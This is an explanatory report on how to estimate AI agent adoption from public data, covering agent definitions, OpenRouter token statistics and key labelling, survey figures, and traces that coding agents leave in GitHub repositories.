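# Measuring how widely AI agents are used, from public usage data

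## What an agent is and what there is to count

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or other software. An agent fixing a bug, for example, opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, often with no human input in between, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

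How widely people use agents matters to forecasters of AI progress and its economic effects, but the full record is in the logs of the companies that run the models. Outsiders have to infer usage from public data: token dashboards, marks that agents leave in public code, surveys, app store estimates, web traffic and company accounts. These sources record different things, so a forecaster has to decide what to count before adding anything up.

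### One task from request to result

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents working on real bug reports from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The agent software sent the bug report to the model, which wrote back a plan. That exchange is one model call. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

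In round 10 the model wrote a request to open a test file and create a script that reproduces the bug. Such a request is called a tool call. The model only writes the request; the software around the model carries it out and puts the result into the next model call. In round 17 the model wrote a test script, in rounds 23 and 28 it ran tests, and in round 31 it summarised the fix and stopped.

A language model keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next, so the software sent it the whole history again in every round. By round 31, the model had to process thirty rounds of plans, files and test results to write a closing summary. Resending the history is the main reason agents use so much text. Bai and colleagues, working with 2025 models, estimated that the average agentic coding task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Providers charge much less for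 the repeated tokens when they are cached.

Each model call also carries an API key, the credential that a customer's software uses to send requests and that the provider uses for billing. A key may serve one person or a whole company. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions, so it cannot tell from its own traffic how many tasks its customers' agents took on.

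The Astropy repair was a benchmark exercise. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday work, with logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). In *TraceLab*, a session keeps its history until it ends, a request is a single job that the user types in, and a step is one model call with the tool calls it produces. The request is closest to what most people mean by a task. A request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average. The median model call read about 119,000 tokens of old history and 875 new ones, and wrote 214.

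### How the definition moves the figure

Anthropic counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. This broad definition suits a company that can see individual tool calls but not how they combine. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, require a system that carries out multi-step tasks autonomously, though 68% of the deployed agents they surveyed ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Staufer and colleagues are stricter, requiring agents to reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, choose their own tools, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely specified tasks. They kept 30 of 95 candidates, though part of that cut was due to tests of prominence and public availability.

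The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents", which are single systems, from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought that "agent" might finally have a meaning agreed widely enough to be useful. He defined it as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition Anthropic quotes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still reported no widely accepted definition. Both are probably right about different groups, since people who build agents have largely agreed on a meaning but people who sell them or write questionnaires about them have not.

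The definition of an agent has a large effect on adoption figures. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, by the software company ChapsVision, surveyed 740 senior executives at firms with revenue of $1 billion or more. Of these, 51% (about 377) reported agents in live production, but only 24% (about 178) had deployed a system that carries out tasks autonomously. Only 10% had deployed systems of several cooperating agents, the nearest thing to the OECD's "agentic AI". A chart in the report gives a fourth figure, 76%, apparently because it also counts early production as live. Marketing explains some of the confusion, since 84% of the executives said that they at least sometimes meet chatbots that vendors market as agents.

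Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) found in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that 16% of enterprise deployments and 27% of startup deployments were agents, defined as systems in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adapts. These are shares of deployments, while ChapsVision's 24% is a share of executives, so the difference between 16% and 24% doesn't show a trend.

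Server logs do not escape the problem. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied Microsoft 365 traffic and treat agency as a matter of degree. Microsoft's Deep Research, which works through a long loop of searches, made 9.38 model calls per user turn. Enterprise Chat made 2.49, and it uses tools as well. The Deep Research logs hold about 691,000 sessions over eight days in June 2026, or 86,000 a day; the chat logs hold 13.2 million for a single day in July. An analyst who admits every tool-using product gets a daily count more than 150 times that of an analyst who insists on long loops. (Some chat sessions may never have called a tool, so a careful count under the wide definition would land somewhat lower.)

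### What a forecaster might want to know

Seven target quantities come up again and again. They run from the easiest to satisfy to the hardest.

| Target quantity | Question it answers | Why forecasters want it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who could use an agent today? | Sets a ceiling on use and shows how fast the technology spreads |
| Active users | Who used one this week or month? | Gives an adoption curve to set beside earlier technologies |
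| Tasks started | How much work do people hand over? | Shows whether agents have become a habit |
| Tokens | How much text do the models process? | Drives demand for chips, data centres and electricity |
| Spending | What will customers pay? | Feeds revenue forecasts and hints at the value buyers expect |
| Tasks completed | How much usable work comes out? | Bears directly on productivity and output |
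| Work done without supervision | How much runs with nobody checking? | Bears on replacing labour, and on how far practice trails capability |

Commentators often treat a figure for one row of the table as if it measured another. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That figure belongs near the top of the table, because an organisation counts even if only one department is running a pilot. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes the same criticism of general AI adoption statistics, which show that firms use AI somewhere but not that agents take part in the work.

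A count of users doesn't show how unevenly they work. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median session contained one request and the average session 9.2. Spending was even more uneven. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61 and the average $9.70, because a few very long sessions accounted for most of the cost. Those sessions matter for forecasting revenue but very little for forecasting adoption.

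Token counts are only loosely related to output, although they are the most tempting measure because they are plentiful and precise. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a robot agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 816,000 tokens to solve a task with tool calls and 156,000 to solve the same task by writing code. Token totals also give extra weight to failed work, because failures can use more tokens than successes. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 problems that all eight of their models solved with the 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, and for the Chinese model Kimi-K2 the difference was about 2 million tokens per problem.

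The number of completed tasks would be the best measure for economic questions, but it is among the hardest to get because outsiders rarely learn whether the user kept the result.

Measuring how much agents work without supervision requires a scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels, ranging from the user as operator to the user as observer. It argues that developers choose the level by design and need not let it rise with capability. Anthropic has published some of the few direct measurements. In its February 2026 study, 73% of tool calls on its public API appeared to have a human in the loop. This is probably an overestimate, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile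 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate isn't comparable with Anthropic's durations, because it measures human working time rather than how long the agent ran.

### The token identity

Four of the things a forecaster might count fit into one equation:

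tokens = users × tasks per user × model calls per task × tokens per call

The equation is true by definition. *TokenCast* (2026) defines the total for a single task in the same way, as the sum of the tokens in each of its model calls. The equation is useful because it shows how much can change on the right-hand side while the number of people stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 people each give a chatbot 5 tasks a day, and each task takes one call of 2,000 tokens. The daily total is 1,000 × 5 × 1 × 2,000 = 10 million tokens. If the same people give the same tasks to an agent that makes 40 calls of 30,000 tokens per task, the total becomes 1,000 × 5 × 40 × 30,000 = 6 billion. Token use rises 600-fold because there are 40 times as many calls and each is 15 times as long, while the number of users and tasks stays the same. An observer who saw only the new total and assumed 2,000 tokens per task and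 5 tasks per person would infer 3 million tasks a day from 600,000 people.

The example's numbers are invented but plausible. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source research agent that averaged 39.5 model calls per task. The developers Zhu and colleagues studied used about 1.4 million input tokens per request, close to the example's 1.2 million, but with fewer calls and longer histories (about 154,000 input tokens per call).

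Growth rates multiply in the same way. If a platform's tokens rise tenfold in a year while calls per task double and tokens per call grow by a factor of 2.5, the number of tasks has only doubled.

The last two factors, calls per task and tokens per call, rise together because each call re-reads what came before. Suppose the first call reads *s* tokens and every later call reads *a* more than the one before it. A task of *K* calls then reads *K* × *s* + *a* × *K*(*K* − 1)/2 tokens. With *s* = 10,500 and *a* = 1,000, forty calls read 420,000 + 780,000 = 1.2 million tokens, or 30,000 per call, as in the example. Twenty calls read 400,000, a third as many, so a modest change in how long agents run can be mistaken for a large change in how much they are used. An increase of 1,000 tokens per call is realistic, if a little low. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, when the history grew from one call to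 the next, it grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. The history doesn't grow indefinitely, because agents summarise it when it nears the model's limit.

The factors also have to be means. Half of the requests in those logs needed at most two model calls, but the mean was 8.8. A forecaster who uses the typical figure of two calls will miss about three quarters of the tokens.

### Three questions for every source

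Each source covers only part of agent use. Zhu and colleagues' logs come from 43 people, mostly working on research software, and Anthropic's study covers only Anthropic's models. A router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from many customers to many models, records only the traffic that customers send through it. Growth in any of these sources may reflect growth in agent use, or it may reflect customers arriving from places the source doesn't cover.

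Measures of agent use depend on what is counted. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from its API, so an agent that makes 100 calls per task gets 50 times the weight of one that makes two. This inflates the share of software work, where long chains of file edits are normal. Token counts can mislead even more. In the coding sessions behind *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), counting only output and uncached input would have included just 0.38% of the tokens. Survey results vary with the wording of the questions, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows for official statistics.

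Knowing whether a publisher would gain from a high or a low number helps in weighing it, though an interest does not prove the number wrong. Anthropic, which sells agents, reports in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* that 80% of organisations already see measurable returns from them. Forrester, which sells advice to companies having difficulty with agents, stresses in *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* how few have anything beyond "agentish" chatbots in meaningful production. Tully and colleagues put true agents at only 16% of enterprise deployments, and this figure deserves some extra trust because their employer, Menlo Ventures, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter and would gain from a higher one. ChapsVision's 24% does not deserve the same extra trust, because ChapsVision sells enterprise search software and argues that companies need better access to their own knowledge before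 agents can work.

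## Reading token dashboards such as OpenRouter's

OpenRouter sells access to more than 400 AI models through one connection, so developers can switch between companies' models without rewriting any software. It keeps roughly 5% of what they spend, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. Because every request passes through its servers, OpenRouter can count tokens across rival model companies.

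For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the provider that ran it, the number of input and output tokens, the response speed and whether the response included a tool call. If the Astropy repair had gone through OpenRouter, there would be a record of every model call, but the records wouldn't show whether the fix worked.

OpenRouter's public *LLM Rankings* page lists the top ten models by tokens over the past day, week and thirty days. Other charts on the page cover companies, tasks, prompt length, tool calls and apps. A separate dataset gives the top 50 models for each day. The totals include both input and output tokens, and cached tokens count in full.

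### The 2025 baseline

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The study used only request records, without access to what users wrote.

The data on what people used the models for comes from a Google text classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts. The classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, or roughly 250 tokens. The average prompt in late 2025 was over 6,000 tokens long, so the classifier processed only about 4% of it. This is especially a problem for agents, because agent software usually opens every call with the same standing instructions, so the label may describe the software better than the task.

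The sample isn't random across customers either, because OpenRouter classifies prompts only from users who agree to it in exchange for a discount. A hobbyist is probably more likely to accept that offer than a bank with confidential code. OpenRouter takes location from billing details, so a multinational that pays from one office appears to do all its work in that office's country.

The study had no direct measure of agents, so Aubakirova and colleagues looked for indirect signs, such as the use of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models' share of tokens rose from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. But that share includes uses that don't involve agents, such as a request for a recipe, and leaves out agents that run on other models. It would also rise if developers released only reasoning models, even if people kept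 using models for the same tasks.

Tool calls measure agent use more directly. The study tracked the share of tokens in requests that ended with a tool call. This includes a chatbot that looks up the weather once, although few people would call it an agent. The metric leaves out the last step of an agent's task, when the model writes its summary and stops. It can also miss agents that write their commands as ordinary text for the software to extract.

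The software-industry site SaaStr reported 2026 figures from a talk by Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer. For one leading model family, about 55% of requests offered the model tools, and it used them 83% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 46%, which matches the share of responses that Clark said ended in a tool call. These are shares of requests, and the share of tokens is probably higher because requests from agents tend to be long.

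The study's other main sign of agent use was prompt length. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, mainly because of programming, where prompts routinely exceed 20,000. A long prompt can come from an agent resending its history, but also from a student pasting in a textbook chapter. The averages are also rough, since the study puts prompt and answer together at just over 5,400 tokens, less than its figure for the prompt alone.

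### Labelling API keys

In 2026 OpenRouter published a more direct measure, which classifies API keys instead of single requests. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) outlines the method, and 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, adds some detail:

1. For each key, OpenRouter tracks how often the model calls tools, how many turns a conversation has and how quickly requests follow one another. There are seven such signals in all.
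2. It weights the signals and combines them into a score.
3. Each month the score puts the key into one of three groups: human, mixed or agentic.
4. All of the key's tokens then count towards that group.

The idea is that people pause to read, think and type, while an agent goes straight from one tool call to the next. Neither source gives the weights or the cutoff scores for sorting keys into groups.

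By this measure, agentic keys overtook human keys on 6 February 2026. 凤凰网 reported that by 10 August agentic keys were using 7.3 trillion tokens and human keys 1.4 trillion. The article doesn't give the period, but the figures fit OpenRouter's overall volume that month only if they are daily. In the last week of September the ratio was about 7 to 1. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts October's total at 790 trillion tokens, with 76% on agentic keys, up from 8% a year earlier.

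The October figures are second-hand, but the total fits with other reports. 790 trillion tokens over 31 days averages about 178 trillion a week, close to the 172 trillion the Chinese press reported for the week of 5 to 11 October. If the ratio of agentic to human tokens was still 7 to 1, human keys accounted for about 11% of the total and mixed keys for the remaining 13%.

Labels can be wrong in both directions. If a shop runs its customer service chatbot on one key and 500 customers are typing at once, requests arrive without a break, even though each customer pauses between messages. If OpenRouter measures the gaps across the whole key, the chatbot will look a lot like an agent, at least on that signal. An agent that waits for a person to approve each step may look human. A company that runs coding agents and staff chat through the same key gets one label for both.

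To see how much this matters, let *a*, *m* and *h* be the fractions of tokens on agentic, mixed and human keys that really come from agents. The true agent share for October is then

0.76*a* + 0.13*m* + 0.11*h*

With *a* = 0.9, *m* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.05, the result is 75%, almost the published figure, because the errors nearly cancel out. With more sceptical values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, it is 57%. Even if agents used none of the tokens on the other keys, the true share would fall below half only if more than a third of the tokens on agentic keys were also used by something other than agents. So agents very probably used most of OpenRouter's tokens in October.

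The 8% figure for October 2025 is much less reliable, because 92% of the tokens were on keys with some other label. If agents accounted for a quarter of those tokens, their true share was 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 31%, and it rose about 2.5-fold over the year rather than 9.5-fold.

There is some reason to suspect that this happened. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming made up more than half of the tokens by November 2025, and they described the median request as part of an "agent-like loop". That is hard to reconcile with 8%. The researchers may have read too much into indirect signs, since plenty of people were still pasting code into chat windows. But it is also likely that many agents ran on keys that OpenRouter labels "mixed" or "human".

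All-or-nothing labels can exaggerate change, too. Suppose the cut-off is 60%, and agents' share of a company's tokens rises from 55% to 65%. OpenRouter would then move all of the company's tokens into the agentic group.

Agents could also use most of the tokens while doing a small minority of the tasks. If an agent task used 600 times as many tokens as a chat, as in the earlier invented example, and agents led chats 7 to 1 in total tokens, there would still be about 86 chats for every agent task. SaaStr suggests that one agent task can use more than 100 times as many tokens as a chat. At exactly 100 times, there would be about 14 chats for every agent task.

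### How much of the world OpenRouter sees

Clark estimated that OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of global inference, the work that AI models do to answer requests. At the time, OpenRouter expected to process about 28 trillion tokens in a week, which implies a weekly world total of about 2,800 trillion.

The estimate was soon out of date. 凤凰网 was still repeating it on 25 August 2026, although six days earlier OpenRouter (2026) had given its volume as more than 10 trillion tokens a day, or 70 trillion a week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the total for the week ending 22 November at 210 trillion, 7.5 times the volume behind Clark's estimate. If OpenRouter's share is still 1%, the world total must also have grown 7.5-fold in under a year. If the world total only doubled, OpenRouter's share rose to nearly 4%, and its growth reflects its own success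 more than the spread of agents.

An older comparison also shows how much usage OpenRouter's dashboard misses. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to a16z's *State of AI*, while OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion.

Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data exclude requests sent directly to a model company's API, as well as use through cloud platforms, companies' own servers, and consumer apps. Most use of Claude Code and Codex is therefore probably missing from the data, since both normally connect directly to their makers, often under a monthly subscription. Aubakirova and colleagues add that people often run small models on their own machines, so use of these models could be growing even while their share on OpenRouter falls.

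OpenRouter also leaves resellers out of its charts comparing agents with humans. This makes sense for labelling, because a reseller's key mixes many customers' traffic, but it omits real customers, some of whom presumably run agents.

Even on the platform, a few large customers can skew the figures. Tool use jumped in May 2025, and the web version of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues attributes most of the jump to one large account. An outsider reading the chart could easily have mistaken it for broad adoption.

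A single model can have the same effect. In early December 2026, the top model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, down 28% from the week before. That drop of about 30 trillion tokens was more than the whole platform processed per week when Clark made his estimate.

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic "a representative cross-section" of how developers and end users use language models. In their limitations section, they call it "only a partial view of the broader ecosystem", which is more accurate. SaaStr argues that the data are a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from the United States and half from elsewhere. But a sample that matches the world geographically can still be unrepresentative in other ways.

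Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small size of the sample. Opinion polls do well with far less than 1% of the population, but pollsters try to choose people at random, whereas OpenRouter's customers chose themselves. They are likely to be people who want to switch between models and who watch prices closely. Much of the recent growth has been in cheap tokens. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between early January and mid-November 2026, paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending only 7.6-fold.

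OpenRouter's data are good evidence that agents use models very differently from people, and that agent traffic has grown fast among customers like OpenRouter's, but they are weak evidence about how many agents there are in the world.

### Other routers

Data from other routers would help show whether OpenRouter is growing with the market or taking customers from competitors. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* names Vercel AI Gateway, LiteLLM, Helicone and Merge Gateway as rivals. Customers can run LiteLLM on their own servers, so there may be no central count of its traffic to publish.

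The closest thing to a second data series covers seven AI providers with roots in the cryptocurrency business. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) puts their October volume at 7.5 times its January level. OpenRouter's October volume was nearly 25 times its January level. This comparison is weak evidence, because the seven providers together are less than 1% of OpenRouter's size and serve an unusual set of customers, but it is consistent with part of OpenRouter's growth coming from gains in market share.

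Some customers may also have moved to OpenRouter because of a security breach. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM and allegedly stole data and API keys from companies that used it. Sacra expects the incident to push customers towards managed services, which would include OpenRouter. A company that switched would add its existing agents' usage to OpenRouter's totals, even if it ran no new agents.

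### Who benefits from the numbers

Three of the study's five authors worked at OpenRouter, and the other two worked at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenRouter. Both companies gain if readers believe that agent use is growing fast and that customers want many models instead of one.

The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026 and announced in November that the purchase was complete (Stripe, 2026). The companies didn't disclose a price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) says investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion months earlier. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* notes that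 Stripe already processes payments for companies that sell AI models, so it now has a stake in both the buying and selling of AI models.

None of this is a reason to doubt the raw counts, since OpenRouter bills customers by the token and model companies can check the published totals against their own logs. More judgment goes into the choices around the counts, especially where to set the cut-off for an agentic key and which charts to publish. OpenRouter has promised to keep its routing neutral and to continue providing "open signals" about how people use models.

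The sale could also distort the data unintentionally. OpenRouter expects to benefit from Stripe's large customer network. If many of those customers start sending their existing AI traffic through OpenRouter, its totals will jump, which will look like growth in agent use.

### Country totals that cover only nine models

News reports often use OpenRouter's data to compare Chinese and American models. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) wrote that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens from 5 to 11 October, with Chinese models accounting for 86.74 trillion and American ones for 18.97 trillion. The 172 trillion is OpenRouter's total, not the world's. The two countries' figures also add up to only 105.71 trillion, which leaves 66 trillion tokens, or 39%, for models from everywhere else. That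 is very hard to believe, because OpenRouter's top ten in early December included no models from a third country.

Chu's article contains enough detail to work out what happened. It gives these figures for individual models:

| Rank | Model | Tokens in the week (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 |
| 2 | Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash | 12.2 |
| 3 | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 11.5 |
| 4 | StepFun Step 5 Preview | 8.84 |
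| 5 | Tencent Hy4 preview | 8.28 |
| 8 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.02 |

The five Chinese models add up to 81.82 trillion tokens. Subtracting that from the Chinese total leaves about 4.9 trillion for every other Chinese model on the platform. This is just below the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in eighth place, so it is the right size for one Chinese model in ninth place. (DeepSeek's figure is rounded, so the remainder could be off by about half a trillion.)

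The American total works out the same way. Subtracting Claude Opus 5.5 leaves 13.95 trillion tokens, or about 7 trillion each for two models in sixth and seventh place, which fits between the counts for fifth and eighth. The "Chinese" and "American" totals are almost certainly sums over the top nine models, with the missing 39% belonging to the hundreds of models further down.

The November report confirms this. Yicai Global states that six of the top nine models were Chinese, with a combined 111.16 trillion tokens, and three were American, with 19.21 trillion. These nine models account for 130.37 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, so 38% is missing again. The list probably stops at nine because of how OpenRouter draws its charts. CodeSOTA's *Agentic · Market trends* (2026) notes that the chart of model companies shows the top nine each week and groups the rest under "Others".

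The headlines about China's lead still hold after the correction, though only barely in October. The top Chinese models had 86.74 trillion of 172 trillion tokens, slightly more than half, so they led even if every uncounted token went to an American model. The reported totals suggest a lead of more than four to one, but the true American share could have been anywhere from 11% to just under 50%.

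Growth rates calculated from these sums are even less reliable. Chu reported that Chinese usage grew by 51% in a week when OpenRouter's total grew by 3.6%. In November the Chinese sum fell by 6.7% while the total rose by 8.2%. When a model climbs from tenth place to ninth, all its tokens are added to the sum and those of the model it displaces are removed. The sum can therefore change sharply even if total use of Chinese models barely changes.

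Adding up only the top nine models can also leave out a large group of less-used ones. In the week ending 24 November 2025, Yicai Global found only one Chinese model in the top nine. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had the full records, found that Chinese open models reached nearly 30% of all tokens in some weeks of 2025.

The safest correction is to divide by the platform's total and report the uncounted part as unknown. The dataset of the top 50 models should make that part much smaller. OpenRouter's list of top apps requires the same care. Adding up the coding agents on it would miss some agent use, because the sum would leave out agents that are too small for the list or that companies have built for themselves.

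## Finding agents' traces in public code

Claude Code and Codex mostly bypass OpenRouter, but much of the code they write ends up on GitHub, where anyone can look for it. GitHub keeps each project in a repository. Programmers save changes in batches called commits, often on a branch (a parallel copy of the code), then open a pull request to propose merging the branch into the main version. Agents can leave traces at each of these stages.

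By default, Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit. Codex rarely signs its commits but works on branches whose names start with "codex/". Some agents label their pull requests or add a sentence such as "Generated with Claude Code" to the text. Configuration files are another trace. For example, CLAUDE.md contains standing instructions for Claude Code, so its presence suggests that someone on the project has set up the agent.

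Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list traces for more than 30 tools, with the approximate number of matches on GitHub on 20 October 2025. These are the most common traces of each kind for four agents:

| Agent | Configuration files | Commits naming the agent | Pull requests from its branches |
|---|---|---|---|
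| Claude Code | 141,000 | 2.7 million | 20,700 |
| Codex | 3,300 | 305 | 2.1 million |
| GitHub Copilot | 45,300 | 190,000 | 338,000 |
| Cursor | 98,300 | 206,000 | 209,000 |

Searching only commits would have made Codex look almost unused, and searching only branches would have put Claude Code last of the four. Adding the columns together doesn't fix this, because it can count the same pull request twice. The researchers' total of 4.4 million for Codex is mainly 2.1 million branch matches plus 2.3 million label matches, and most of these are probably the same pull requests.

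In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found the same split in World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They compared it with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex had 814,522 of those pull requests but only 843 commits in the archive, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The commit count also depends on which trace is searched for. Searching only the author field for Anthropic's address found 28,154 of the Claude Code commits, about one in thirty.

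The archive's count of 850,157 is less than a third of the 2.7 million on GitHub, although both cover nearly the same months. Khosravani and Mockus removed copied repositories, and the archive lacks many recent commits.

### One repository, step by step

Robbes's team first used these traces to estimate adoption in established projects. They then repeated the procedure on newer projects in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). A project qualifies if it has at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and isn't a copy of another project.

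Take an invented weather library with 140 stars and 60 commits since it first used an agent.

1. The script downloads the list of files and finds CLAUDE.md. That is enough to count the library as an adopter.
2. It also checks .gitignore, a list of files that programmers keep out of the shared repository. If the team had kept CLAUDE.md private, an entry here would still count as adoption.
3. It goes through the pull requests opened since 1 January 2025. Two came from "codex/" branches, one with three commits and one with four, so the script tags all seven commits as AI-assisted.
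4. It reads the history of the main version and drops 10 commits that are routine housekeeping or come from ordinary bots. Of the remaining 50, five name Claude as co-author.
5. It links commits in the main version to the pull requests they came from, because the Codex commits have no mark of their own.

The last step depends on how the project merges its pull requests. An ordinary merge keeps each commit's identifying code, so the script can match commits directly. A "rebase" gives the commits new codes, and a "squash" combines them into one new commit. Suppose the library's maintainer rebased the first Codex pull request and squashed the second. The script then counts 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 AI-assisted commits out of 50, or 18%, which the researchers call "consistent" use.

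Without the link to pull requests, the figure would be 10%. If the maintainer had not squashed the four commits, it would be 12 out of 53, or 23%, and the library would move up to "pervasive" use even though its code would be the same.

### Which estimate belongs to which date

The team reran the procedure on the established projects in early April 2026. Of 127,670 projects, 18,768 had agent files or mentioned them in .gitignore. Another 15,015 had neither but had agent commits. The low estimate is the total of these two groups, 33,783 projects, or 26.46%.

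The high estimate is meant to include projects whose agent use the searches missed. Only 64.66% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the commit search finds the same proportion of the projects that use agents but have no agent files, the 15,015 it found imply a total of about 23,200 such projects (15,015 ÷ 0.6466). This raises the overall total to roughly 42,000 projects, or 32.89%.

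| Date of the run | Projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Established | 15.85% | 22.60% |
| 21 February 2026 | Established | 22.20% | 28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | Established | 26.46% | 32.89% |
| Early April 2026 | New | 71.83% | 76.15% |

The versions are easy to mix up because October's high estimate is almost the same as February's low one, and a later version of the first study gives the February range in its summary but still has the October table in the body. In their paper on traces, Robbes and colleagues round the October result to between 15 and 20%.

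For the established projects, the low estimate grew 1.67-fold in a little over five months. Some of this growth may come from better detection, since the researchers added agents to their list during that period. The measure also hardly ever falls, because a project with one agent commit in its history still counts as an adopter even if nobody there uses an agent again.

### New projects are different projects

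The 12,794 new projects all started after 29 August 2025. When both groups were measured on the same date in April, new projects were 2.7 times as likely as established ones to show agent use. A forecaster who compared October's 15.85% with the new projects' 71.83% would therefore overestimate growth, seeing a 4.5-fold rise in under six months when the rise over time was only 1.67-fold.

Pooling the two April samples gives 42,973 adopters among 140,464 projects, or 30.6%. That is four percentage points above the rate for established projects alone, because the pooled sample includes newer projects, which adopt at a higher rate. The overall rate will keep rising as new projects replace old ones, even if no established project changes.

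The 71.83% probably overstates agent use among new projects generally. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. If projects with agents were three times as likely to qualify, a true share of 46% would produce the observed 72%. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and one developer accounts for 110 of the adopting repositories, more than Microsoft.

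### Hidden use and false matches

Some agents don't sign their commits, and Claude Code has a setting that turns its signature off. Some developers let an agent write the code, then check and commit it themselves.

Robbes and colleagues found a hint that unmarked agent use is common. The median commit without an agent mark added 10 lines in established projects and 29 in new ones. They doubt that people suddenly write three times as much code per commit and suspect that agents helped write some of these commits. That seems likely, though new projects may also have larger commits because their developers are still building the basics. Comparing these projects with ones that were equally new before 2025 would help settle the question.

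If every match is genuine, the true share of projects that use agents is the share with a match divided by the detection rate, which is the proportion of agent-using projects that the search finds.

| April 2026 sample | Visible share | True share if detection is 80% | True share if detection is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established projects | 26.5% | 33% | 53% |
| New projects | 71.8% | 90% | 144% |

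Because 144% is impossible, the search must find at least 72% of the agent users among the new projects. This minimum may not apply to established projects, where lighter use gives agents fewer chances to leave a trace.

The researchers' high estimate for established projects amounts to a detection rate of 80%. It assumes that projects without agent configuration files hide their agent commits no more often than projects with such files. But a developer who hides these files is probably also more likely to switch off the signature, so the true share could well exceed the high estimate.

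Changes in detection can also hide growth. If the share of projects using agents rises from 20% to 32% while the share of those projects that are detected falls from 80% to 50%, measured use is 16% of all projects both times.

Counting configuration files can also overstate adoption, because one file counts even if somebody only tried the agent for an afternoon. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with Claude files, of which 63.6% also had commits with Claude's signature. The rest may have given up on the agent or may not sign their commits. In the first study, Robbes's team looked at the 500 projects whose visible agent commits fell most steeply to zero. Half had edited their agent files afterwards, so at least some were probably still using agents.

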